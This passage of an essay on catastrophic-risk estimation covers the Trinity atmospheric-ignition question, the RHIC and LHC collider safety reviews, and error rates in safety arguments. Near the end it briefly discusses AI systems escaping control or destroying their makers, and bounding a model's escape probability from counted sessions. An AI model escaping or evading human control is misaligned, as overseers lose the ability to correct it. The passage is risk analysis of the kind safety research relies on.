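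Someone may have estimated a probability during the war in a paper that is now lost, and historians have not seen the 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller. But Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, knew of no such estimate, and Konopinski and Teller gave none in 1946. The figure is therefore not reliable evidence of how dangerous the Trinity test was, though it may show how much danger Compton would have tolerated. It is equally worth asking whether anyone calculated the probabilities of disaster that AI developers quote.

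### How sure the physicists were in 1945

Horgan asked Bethe whether he had thought about the air igniting at the Trinity test. Bethe said he had not. He was worried that the initiator, a part he had helped to design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. He also insisted that it was absolutely clear before the test that the air would not ignite.

Bethe was speaking 46 years later and got at least one date wrong, placing Compton's interview in about 1947 or 1948. In a comment reproduced by Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, the historian of nuclear weapons Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the subject and was playing down how much concern remained in 1945. Wellerstein mentions a stronger version of this argument by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, in *The Doomsday Machine*. He does not accept all of it, but he thinks Ellsberg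 shows that nobody at the time could dismiss the danger as nonsense.

Teller's letter to Fermi of October 1945, which Wellerstein quotes on his blog Restricted Data, gives some support to this view. Teller wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He thought the risks had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein notes that Teller had a reason to say this, since he wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, and admitting some doubt about the previous test made his confidence about the next one more persuasive. Still, he wrote it within months of the test, to a colleague who had been there.

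Fermi's offer to take bets on the end of the world is harder to use as evidence. Bethe remembered it as a joke to relieve the tension, and thought a few people might have taken the bet. In another version, the bet was on whether the bomb would destroy New Mexico or the whole world. Time magazine reported that an unnamed "distinguished scientist" had offered ten to one that the bomb would set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Nobody who bet on the world ending could have collected, so the odds are not evidence of what Fermi or anyone else believed.

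The joke does show that people at the site knew about the idea. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior organiser of wartime research, heard someone mention it only minutes before the explosion. When the flash was much larger and longer than he expected, he immediately thought the atmosphere had ignited. In a recollection printed in Harvard Gazette's *Now I have become death, the destroyer of the worlds* (2025), the physicist Emilio Segrè said he also briefly wondered whether the atmosphere was catching fire, although he knew that others had carefully considered this and ruled it out. Their momentary fright is not evidence that either man had doubted the calculation beforehand.

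Hawkins, a philosopher of science, gave the official view in his secret history of Los Alamos. He wrote that "science and common sense" ruled out igniting the air, since the repulsion between nuclei was among the best understood facts in physics. But he added that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth remained, because matter can in theory turn into energy, though the general stability of matter in the universe was evidence against this. He thought exploding stars might one day provide more evidence, but admitted that almost nothing was known about them.

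In 1951, before the first large hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the calculation from first principles, using newer knowledge of fusion. Wellerstein says they found better ways to approach the problem but reached essentially the same conclusion. He doubts that Teller expected to find a danger, but the request suggests that Teller thought the 1946 answer was not good enough for a much bigger bomb.

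### The scare of 1975

In November 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, brought Buck's figure of three in a million to a new audience in "The Ultimate Catastrophe", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He warned that an accidental chain reaction could burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans, and melt the planet to its core. He wanted somebody to repeat the old calculations on a modern computer.

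Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He opposed nuclear war, as Dudley did, but saw no need to add a false reason to the many good ones for opposing it.

Bethe was right that air either can sustain the reaction or cannot, so a probability can only express how likely physicists are to have misunderstood something. By 1976 they had measured how readily nitrogen fuses and had watched many far larger explosions. They had done neither in July 1945, so more doubt was reasonable then, even though the air was just as safe.

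Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, was less polite than Bethe. In a classified letter to the US energy authorities, he declined to clear up Dudley's confusion about things like "aether energy", but reported that extremely conservative calculations ruled out a runaway reaction in air or sea, even for bombs of unrealistic size. Dudley accepted some of the criticism but proposed new ways in which the oceans might burn. Bernard Feld, the *Bulletin*'s editor, ended the exchange by explaining that ordinary hydrogen needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun to fuse. He joked that letting Bethe answer again might start a chain reaction he could not contain. Wellerstein thinks the dispute helped prompt the Livermore study by Weaver and Wood, which gave Dudley the recalculation he had asked for.

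Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* (2023) retold the story with some changes. Its Oppenheimer takes the problem to Albert Einstein instead of Compton. Nolan told the *New York Times* that he chose Einstein because everyone knows who he is. Einstein had no part in the Manhattan Project, and Wiescher and Langanke add that he knew little about nuclear reactions. The film correctly has Teller raise the danger at Berkeley, but it moves his proposal for a hydrogen bomb, which had led to the question, to a much later date. Wellerstein nevertheless thinks the film makes it reasonably clear that the scientists did not expect the air to ignite.

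### How they decided to go ahead

In Buck's article, Compton seems to decide alone whether the project should continue. He was Oppenheimer's superior in 1942, but by 1945 Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos and General Leslie Groves commanded the whole project. None of the accounts describes a meeting where someone weighed the remaining risk against the value of the test. The physicists seem to have treated ignition as a technical question and to have seen nothing left to decide once they thought they had answered it.

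The people who checked before Trinity whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere all worked on the project, and there is no sign that anyone without a stake in it reviewed their work. Bethe did the first estimate, and Teller then gave the problem to Konopinski. Teller had raised the alarm himself, so he was unlikely to overlook the danger when he helped investigate it. But he also wanted to build a hydrogen bomb, and a finding that bombs could ignite the air would have ended that plan.

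Secrecy made such a review very difficult, though it would have been hard anyway because much of the world's expertise on fusion, including Bethe's, was already inside the project. Secrecy may also have kept the answer from people within the project. If Bethe was right that Compton never saw the calculations, then Compton, one of the two men who had talked by the lake in 1942, did not know how the others had resolved the matter. Whether the political leadership heard of the risk is also unclear. According to a reader's comment on Restricted Data, Ellsberg found no evidence that the scientists ever told the civilian authorities. But Conant, a civilian official, did know, so this can only be true of people above him.

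Rivalry with Germany gave Compton and Oppenheimer a reason to continue in 1942. They did not know that the German effort was already slowing. Speer wrote that he had asked Heisenberg whether scientists could keep a fission reaction under control with absolute certainty, and that Heisenberg gave no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth might become a glowing star under his rule, and sometimes joked that scientists might set the globe on fire. Ball argues that Germany had no bomb because its scientists doubted they could build one in time to affect the war, though some people have attributed it to this fear. The fission reaction Speer asked about could not have spread through air, which contains no uranium to split. Germany surrendered in May 1945, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain why the Americans went ahead with the Trinity test that July.

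A serious objection from outside the field came only after the war, when the US Navy was preparing to explode an atomic bomb underwater at Bikini Atoll. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied matter at high pressure, wrote to Bethe that the explosion might start fusion in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He worried most that the public might later learn that scientists had taken even a slight risk of this kind on flimsy evidence, and that the backlash could destroy the freedom of science. Los Alamos forwarded his views to Groves. Wellerstein found no clear sign that Bridgman's views changed the plans for the test, but he wonders whether they prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write up their calculation, which they finished five months later.

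## Particle colliders and the evidence from cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides beams of gold nuclei. A letter in the July issue of *Scientific American* raised the danger of black holes. In his reply, the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of an unfamiliar kind of matter, and compared them to ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. The press took up the story, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the possible disasters. The fears returned in 2008, when the European laboratory CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. The LHC collides protons, and sometimes lead nuclei, at much higher energies than RHIC.

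The physicists could not repeat the 1946 method, because the colliders were meant to explore some of the theory they needed for it. But cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, so the physicists could look for any damage those collisions had done.

### What people feared

One fear was that a particle collision could change the state of empty space. Physicists think the vacuum has a structure and might exist in several states, somewhat as water can be liquid or ice. If our vacuum is not in the lowest-energy state, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of vacuum with lower energy. The bubble would grow at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

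Another fear was that a collision would make a microscopic black hole, which would sink into the Earth and swallow it. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues calculated in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which grew out of Brookhaven's review, that gravity in a RHIC collision would reach at most 10⁻²² of the strength needed. The mass and size they list actually give about 10⁻³³, so their error overstated the danger. But they assumed ordinary gravity, and in some theories space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes much stronger over very short distances. The legal scholar Johnson (2017) writes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, and that two teams showed in 2001 that the LHC might.

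Strangelets were the main worry at RHIC. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain many strange quarks, which are heavier, and in 1984 Edward Witten suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Kent, the physicist who later asked Bethe about Compton's figure, lists five conditions for a disaster:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
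2. Strangelets with a negative electric charge can be stable.
3. A collision at RHIC can make a negative strangelet that lasts long enough to be dangerous.
4. The strangelet survives the further collisions that slow it down and bring it to rest.
5. It then fuses with nuclei to form larger negative strangelets, and keeps growing until it has consumed the Earth.

The charge matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them, surround itself with electrons and behave like an odd but harmless atom. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, become positive, then capture electrons until it was negative again. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that above about 1.5 billionths of a gram a strangelet could go on growing whatever its charge. Such growth would eventually reduce the Earth to a ball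 roughly 100 metres in radius.

### Counting nature's collisions

When two beams meet head-on, all their energy can go into making new particles. A cosmic ray strikes a target at rest, so much of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. To match a collider whose beams each have energy E per proton, it needs about

E(cosmic ray) ≈ 2E² / mc²

where mc² is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, about 0.94 GeV (a GeV is 1,000 MeV). The LHC's design energy was 7,000 GeV per beam, so a matching cosmic ray needs about 100 million GeV. Physicists have observed cosmic rays with a thousand times more.

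Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, CERN's safety report, set out the comparison as follows.

1. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays above the matching energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second, or one every 600,000 years or so.
2. Over the whole surface and 4.5 billion years, this comes to more than 3 × 10²² collisions.
3. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors would see about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life, so nature has already carried out about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth.
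4. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, which raises the number to a billion. Counting all the stars in the visible universe raises it to about 10³¹.
5. The Earth, the Sun and other stars are still here.

A separate count in *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) gives 6 × 10²² collisions on the Earth in four billion years, about twice as many.

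We can use our survival to put an upper limit on the risk. Suppose each collision has a probability q of starting a disaster, and N such collisions have already occurred in nature. The probability that none started a disaster is e^(−qN), so if q were much larger than 1/N, our survival would have been very unlikely. A collider that makes n collisions therefore has at most about an n/N chance of causing a disaster.

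In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees applied the cosmic-ray argument to vacuum decay. They counted the cosmic-ray collisions that happened close enough for a bubble of new vacuum to have reached us by now. Jaffe and colleagues put the number at about 10⁴⁷ for iron nuclei at RHIC's energy. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. This limits the risk to at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶, or 2 × 10⁻²⁶ if only nuclei as heavy as gold can trigger the decay.

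For strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues looked at the Moon. Cosmic rays that reach the Earth mostly hit the light nuclei of the air, but the Moon has no atmosphere and its surface contains iron. They assumed that only one in a million of the strangelets made there would survive being slowed down, compared with those at RHIC. The limit then depended on which collisions can make strangelets at all:

| Collisions assumed to make strangelets | Number on the Moon in 5 billion years | Number after allowing for break-up | Highest risk from ten years of RHIC |
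|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 |

They took the first row most seriously because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies. The last row matches RHIC most closely, and in that case the Moon's survival is no evidence of safety.

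### The problem of slow strangelets

The Moon's survival is weaker evidence than the allowance for break-up suggests, because collider products can move much more slowly than those of cosmic rays. In a collider the two beams have equal and opposite momentum, so their products can be nearly at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, everything it makes flies off at close to the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would almost certainly break apart before it stopped. If collisions made strangelets only at rest relative to the centre of the collision, those made at RHIC might survive even though none made on the Moon ever had.

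To close this gap, Dar and colleagues considered collisions between cosmic rays in space. Occasionally two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy meet almost head-on, and any strangelet they make is slow. It would drift in the surrounding gas until the gas formed a star, then consume the star in an explosion resembling a supernova. They estimated that a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ · p slow strangelets, where p is the probability that one collision makes one. A typical galaxy has some 25 billion stars but no more than about five supernovae in a thousand years. They reasoned that astronomers would notice if strangelets increased that number by half, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. This puts the risk from ten years of running RHIC below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or two in 100 million.

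Dar and colleagues made their limit weaker, and so safer to rely on, by counting only collisions between nuclei as heavy as lead at RHIC's energy or above. Jaffe and colleagues thought this far too cautious, and got a limit of 10⁻²¹ by including iron and lower energies. But Dar and colleagues also assumed that a strangelet lasts the millions of years a star takes to form. A strangelet that decayed after a second would never reach a star, but it would last long enough to stop in the walls around RHIC and start growing.

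The Moon argument holds even if strangelets are short-lived, and the star argument holds even if fast ones do not survive. But neither argument rules out a strangelet that is both short-lived and always made at rest. Jaffe and colleagues considered this possibility highly contrived, but they admitted that observation alone gave no fully satisfactory limit.

Dar and colleagues found that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for the LHC. Its lead beams have about 30 times the energy of RHIC's gold beams, and cosmic rays become much rarer as their energy rises. The upper limit on the risk from ten years of running would rise to about one in a thousand, so they advised finding better safety arguments before the LHC started.

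By 2008 RHIC had run for several years, and Ellis and colleagues could replace some of the earlier assumptions with its measurements. The particles came out in the proportions expected from matter at about 1.6 trillion degrees, which is hot enough to melt almost any strangelet. The raw material for strangelets also became less dense as the collision energy rose, so the LHC was less likely to make them than RHIC. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and they behaved like gold nuclei. This supported using the Moon's iron as a substitute for heavier nuclei. These measurements helped in judging the LHC, but they came too late for the decision to start RHIC.

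### Black holes and dense stars

Most physicists expect a microscopic black hole to vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds by emitting Hawking radiation. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on this, but nobody had observed the radiation, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it. CERN commissioned a study of what would happen if the theory were wrong. Ellis and colleagues still used the Hawking radiation argument in 2008, so Johnson goes too far in writing that CERN stopped using it after 2004.

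In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) supposed that black holes never evaporate and asked whether any danger would already be visible in nature. Electrically charged black holes would interact strongly with matter, so if cosmic rays made them, the Earth would have been collecting the lighter ones, and the Sun the heavier ones, for billions of years. Neutral black holes were the difficulty, because one made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth with about one collision, and even the Sun would not stop it. The LHC, however, might make one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.

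White dwarfs and neutron stars, the collapsed remains of dead stars, are dense enough to stop neutral black holes and to feed them quickly. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance within which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. Giddings and Mangano divided the possibilities into two overlapping ranges:

- If the distance is less than about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the solar system would end first.
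- If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers know to be a billion years old or more.

Every possible distance falls into at least one of these ranges. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside the stars, much as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had exaggerated the heating of the air.

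Dense stars with very strong magnetic fields, such as neutron stars, are less useful as evidence because the fields drain energy from cosmic rays before they reach the surface. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of the legal dispute, the argument for safety came to rely mainly on eight white dwarfs with the right mass, age and magnetic field. Neutron stars gave additional support, because a cosmic ray could instead hit an ordinary companion star and make a neutral black hole that would fly into the neutron star. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga still argued that the danger remained, and Johnson reports that Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points but not all.

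### Why our own survival proves less than it seems

The argument from survival has a statistical flaw, because only planets that have survived have observers to examine their past. Even if disasters had destroyed nearly every planet, observers on the remaining ones would find no such disaster in their own planet's history. This bias is called an observer selection effect.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that the observer selection effect is weaker for strangelets and black holes, because people can check objects whose destruction would not have killed them. The other planets still have their normal masses, and astronomers can see very old stars. Vacuum decay is harder to check for, because the bubble would travel at the speed of light and nobody could see that it had destroyed somewhere else before it reached them.

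For this case they used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters strike at random once every τ years on average, a region of space survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). Frequent disasters would leave few regions intact long enough to form planets late, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 55 times as likely to survive for 5 billion years as for 9 billion, and most observers would live on planets much older than ours.

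Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They then took from Jaffe and colleagues' work the cautious assumption that such disasters happen naturally at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would cause them. This limits the risk from accelerators to one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year. The limit is far weaker than the one Jaffe and colleagues gave for the vacuum, mostly because a thousand is such a low figure for the ratio. Correcting for observer selection weakens the limit by only about a factor of ten.

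The estimate of planet formation could be off by perhaps 20 per cent, and Tegmark and Bostrom treated the rate of disasters as constant, but neither problem would change the result much. If a collider created conditions that occur nowhere else, however, the Earth's age would not be evidence about the risk.

### A limit on the risk is not the risk

Kent accepted that a disaster at RHIC was very unlikely. He objected to the way physicists had used their limits to reassure the public.

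The figure of two in 100 million is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. The risk may well be zero, and Kent thought it was exactly zero if current theory is right. Buck, by contrast, presented the figure attributed to Compton as a calculated risk. But Kent argued that people who rely on the limit alone must ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the limit allows.

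Kent multiplied each limit by the world's population, then about six billion. Two in 100 million gives an expected 120 deaths. The limit from the Moon, one in 100,000, gives 60,000. He thought no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and under the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. Álvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel and had helped derive the first limit, called the multiplication "absurd", but insurers and safety regulators routinely make the same kind of calculation.

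Some of the first reassurances were wrong. The first version of the Brookhaven review described limits as weak as one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". It also placed the limit from supernovae 10⁸ times below what safety required, but at a risk 10⁸ times that limit, the Earth would probably have been destroyed within five years. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, but at the highest risk their limit allowed, about one disaster would be expected in that time.

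Jaffe and colleagues removed their reassurances after Kent complained, and stated in the revised version that they were not deciding what risk was acceptable. But Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly based on the first version. He did not know of Brookhaven seeking approval again, and the lab's website still linked to the original in April 2003.

In a 2015 note he added that even the numerical limits were optimistic. They correspond to a risk at which one disaster would have been expected on the Moon so far, and the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent (e⁻¹) chance of surviving. A limit with 95 per cent confidence would be about three times higher.

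To find an acceptable level of risk, Kent looked at British rules for radioactive waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident until it was below one in a million per year. Such an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people. Killing everyone is roughly a billion times worse than killing five, so a consistent limit would be a billion times lower, well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting future generations too, he estimated that the limit should be below 10⁻²². Tegmark and Bostrom's figure of 10⁻¹² is a thousand times too high even by the first standard, although they called it reassuringly small.

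One objection Kent considered was that RHIC might lead to discoveries that saved many lives, and that such benefits could justify some risk. He replied that this would make the risk worth taking but not negligible, as the laboratories had claimed it was. People at CERN and Brookhaven had also discussed accepting any risk smaller than that of a deadly asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent saw no reason why that danger should justify adding an avoidable one. The objection that risk limits such as 10⁻¹⁵ would make most activities impossible is harder to dismiss, since hardly anyone can demonstrate so small a risk for anything new. Kent thought more research and cautious early runs could have considerably lowered the upper bounds on RHIC's risk.

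### The case from theory

Jaffe and colleagues replied that the numerical limits had never been the main argument. They believed that established physics excluded a disaster even without the evidence from the Moon. A heavy-ion collision is extremely hot and a strangelet is cold, so producing a strangelet in one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. A typical dangerous strangelet, with the mass of 20 protons and a charge of −1, would need 22 strange quarks. In their model, each extra proton or neutron that has to stick to the lump multiplies the probability by 0.02, and each strange quark multiplies it by another 0.2. This gives about one such strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions, or a probability of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's ten years. They also pointed out that inventing odd properties for a strangelet to get round a limit does not make it any more likely to exist.

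This is a strong reply on the physics. It also explains why the limits looked so weak, since they were meant to hold even under assumptions that nobody believed. Kent did not examine whether theory alone was enough, but he noted that the laboratories had originally given the public a different argument. The theory and the observations are not fully independent, because physicists need some theory to work out what a strangelet would do to the Moon. A calculated probability of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ is also only as reliable as the model behind it, a problem that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg later examined.

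### In court

Opponents of the LHC sued to stop it, but no court held a trial on the physics. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed one case in September 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. The European Court of Human Rights refused to issue an emergency order in 2008, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint in 2010.

Johnson argues that courts have the power to stop activities that endanger life, citing an American court that considered halting a coal mine beneath a railway in 1946. He thinks judges would have struggled with the LHC because almost everyone able to assess the danger had some connection with the experiment. About half the world's particle physicists used CERN. Four of the five people who wrote its 2008 safety report worked there, and Giddings had already arranged a visiting post there.

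In 2010 John Ellis, the report's first author, told *Physics World* that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion". Johnson sees this as a sign that the reviewers were not detached. Ellis said that each new speculation came back to the same cosmic-ray argument, and that the community had a right to see CERN demonstrate it. Both could be true. The reviewers' ties are a good reason to want outside checks, but anyone who knows how many cosmic rays arrive and how old the stars are can check the argument.

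### Whether nature has tested AI

For AI, the closest equivalent to the cosmic-ray evidence might come from other civilisations. Tegmark and Bostrom's list of dangers from space includes a hostile race of robots that colonises the galaxy, and their limit of about one sterilising disaster per billion years applies to this danger too. If civilisations often built AI, lost control of it and left behind machines that spread between the stars, some of those machines might have reached the Earth or changed the sky in ways astronomers could see. Astronomers have found no sign of them, which is some evidence against that combination of events.

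The quiet sky is very weak evidence about whether people will keep control of AI on Earth. Nobody knows whether any other civilisation has built AI, so N could be zero, in which case n/N sets no limit. Machines could also destroy their makers and never leave the planet. And if spreading machines wiped out the planets they reached, only people on the remaining planets could observe a quiet sky. Tegmark and Bostrom state that their limit does not in general apply to disasters that become possible only after somebody develops a technology.

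Another comparison is with living organisms, which have copied themselves for billions of years. None has consumed the whole planet, because food runs out and predators and diseases evolve. AI systems that copied themselves would also run into limits, such as the supply of computers. But bacteria cannot plan ways around their limits. Humans, the one species that plans well, have spread across the world and now decide the fate of many other species, so the comparison gives at least as much reason for worry as for comfort.

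AI developers could instead count their own systems' runs. If a model completed ten million sessions without escaping, the same calculation would put the chance of escape below about three in ten million per session, with 95 per cent confidence. The estimate would apply only to the same model under the same conditions. A more capable model, or one with wider access to the internet, might escape when the old one could not, just as a slow strangelet might survive when a fast one would break apart.

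## How often safety calculations are wrong

The physicists who reviewed RHIC put the chance that it would make a dangerous strangelet at 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Even careful people make mistakes far more often than that. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out what this means for anyone who must act on such a figure.

A report on a risk gives the chance of disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. To get the overall chance, a reader has to add the cases in which the reasoning is flawed:

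P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A)

Here X means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound. The number in the report is P(X|A), the probability of X given A.

Suppose the reported chance of disaster is one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and puts the chance of a serious flaw in it at one in a thousand. The reader thinks disaster is unlikely even if there is a flaw, and puts the chance of disaster in that case at one in a thousand too. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is then one in a million. This brings the total chance of disaster to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The total would hardly change if the reported figure were one in a trillion, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

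The same formula applies to a claim that something cannot happen. Bethe's statement that igniting the air was "simply impossible" sets P(X|A) to zero, but the second term, which covers the chance that the argument is wrong, remains, and it was larger in July 1945 than when he wrote in 1976. If a report puts the risk at one in ten, an extra one in a million from that term makes no practical difference.

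### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can fail. Its theory is the general background, such as Newton's law of gravity. Its model applies the theory to one case. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer has to decide which other planets to include. The calculation then turns the model into a number. The theory and the model do not have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the question. If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are all good enough, then

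P(A) = P(T) · P(M|T) · P(C)

"Probing the Improbable" gives Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as an example of a failed theory. Kelvin calculated from the planet's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. As an example of a failed calculation, the paper cites a spacecraft that NASA lost at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

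Nobody has counted how often risk assessments contain mistakes, so Ord and colleagues used error rates from other kinds of work:

| Kind of error | Rate | Main weakness as a guide |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted biomedical papers | 0.006 per cent, or an estimated 0.1 to 1 per cent if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best | Many flawed papers are never retracted, and some retractions are for fraud |
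| Wrong drug doses in hospitals | 1 to 2 per cent | Hospital staff have less time to check than physicists |
| Faulty statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11 per cent | Most were slips in rounding or copying |
| Errors in working spreadsheets | About 88 per cent | An error may not affect the result that matters |

From the hospital figures they guessed that a simple calculation goes wrong about once in a thousand times. But none of these rates measures how often a safety argument contains a flaw that would change its conclusion. Many errors are harmless. The RHIC reviewers' mistake about the strength of gravity, for example, did not change their conclusion. The rates are good evidence that serious flaws are far more common than one in a billion, but poor evidence for any particular figure, including one in a thousand.

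### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American test.

The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits the isotope lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. Only about 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. The designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. But a fast neutron can also split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, leaving a neutron to cause further reactions. The bomb therefore made much more tritium than planned. The extra fusion released more neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

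Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the nuclear theory but left out a reaction. They make a small error in calling the process the decay of lithium-7, which is stable and breaks up only when something hits it.

The explosion threw up pulverised coral, which within hours was falling as radioactive ash on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll more than 150 kilometres to the east. The Americans did not evacuate the islanders until about two days later. Many had radiation burns and lost their hair, and some later developed thyroid tumours. They returned home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because they feared the remaining contamination. Ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the declared danger area. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The harm was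 due partly to the unexpected yield and partly to the commanders' decision to go ahead after learning the night before that the winds were becoming less favourable.

Bravo is good evidence that expert weapons scientists could overlook an important reaction even when the stakes were high. The 1946 calculation about igniting the air also depended on a list of reactions, and it came from the same laboratory. But Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield, so they used their best guess about lithium-7, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made the most dangerous assumption wherever they lacked knowledge. If Bravo's designers had done the same, they would have counted all the lithium as fuel, two and a half times as much as they did. Very roughly, that would have raised their forecast to between 10 and 20 megatons, a range that includes the actual yield.

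A worst-case assumption can cover some reactions that nobody has thought of. Whatever two nitrogen nuclei turn into, they cannot release more than about 27.2 MeV, the energy from forming silicon. With that figure instead of the 17.7 MeV assumed in 1946, fusion would replace at most about 95 per cent of the energy the air was losing, rather than 62 per cent, so the reaction still could not spread. But the assumption does not protect against a mistake about how fast hot air cools, or against a reaction that involves other nuclei. Ord and colleagues conclude that cautious values alone are not enough, because the theory, the model or the arithmetic could still be wrong.

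### Applying the formula to colliders

The upper limit that Dar and colleagues put on the strangelet risk at RHIC works out at two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument for that limit. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the limit. They also pointed out that RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the safety argument ignored the observer selection effect. Correcting this flaw still left a very low limit.

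For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues started from how much harm people might accept. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster had to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought nobody could justify that much confidence without a further argument. They wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to study the question before anyone relied on the safety report alone.

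The numbers were only illustrations, and physicists had some grounds for an estimate below 0.15 per cent. Even if CERN's report were flawed, a disaster would require the collider to produce a black hole that lasted instead of evaporating and then grew quickly inside the Earth, even though similar black holes had not destroyed white dwarfs. A mistake in the section on white dwarfs would not make the first two conditions, production and survival, any more likely.

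### Objections

The chance of disaster given a flawed argument is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. In the one-in-a-billion example, raising this guess from one in a thousand to one in ten makes the total about one in 10,000. Lowering it to one in a million makes the total about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny reported figure is overconfident than for calculating a replacement.

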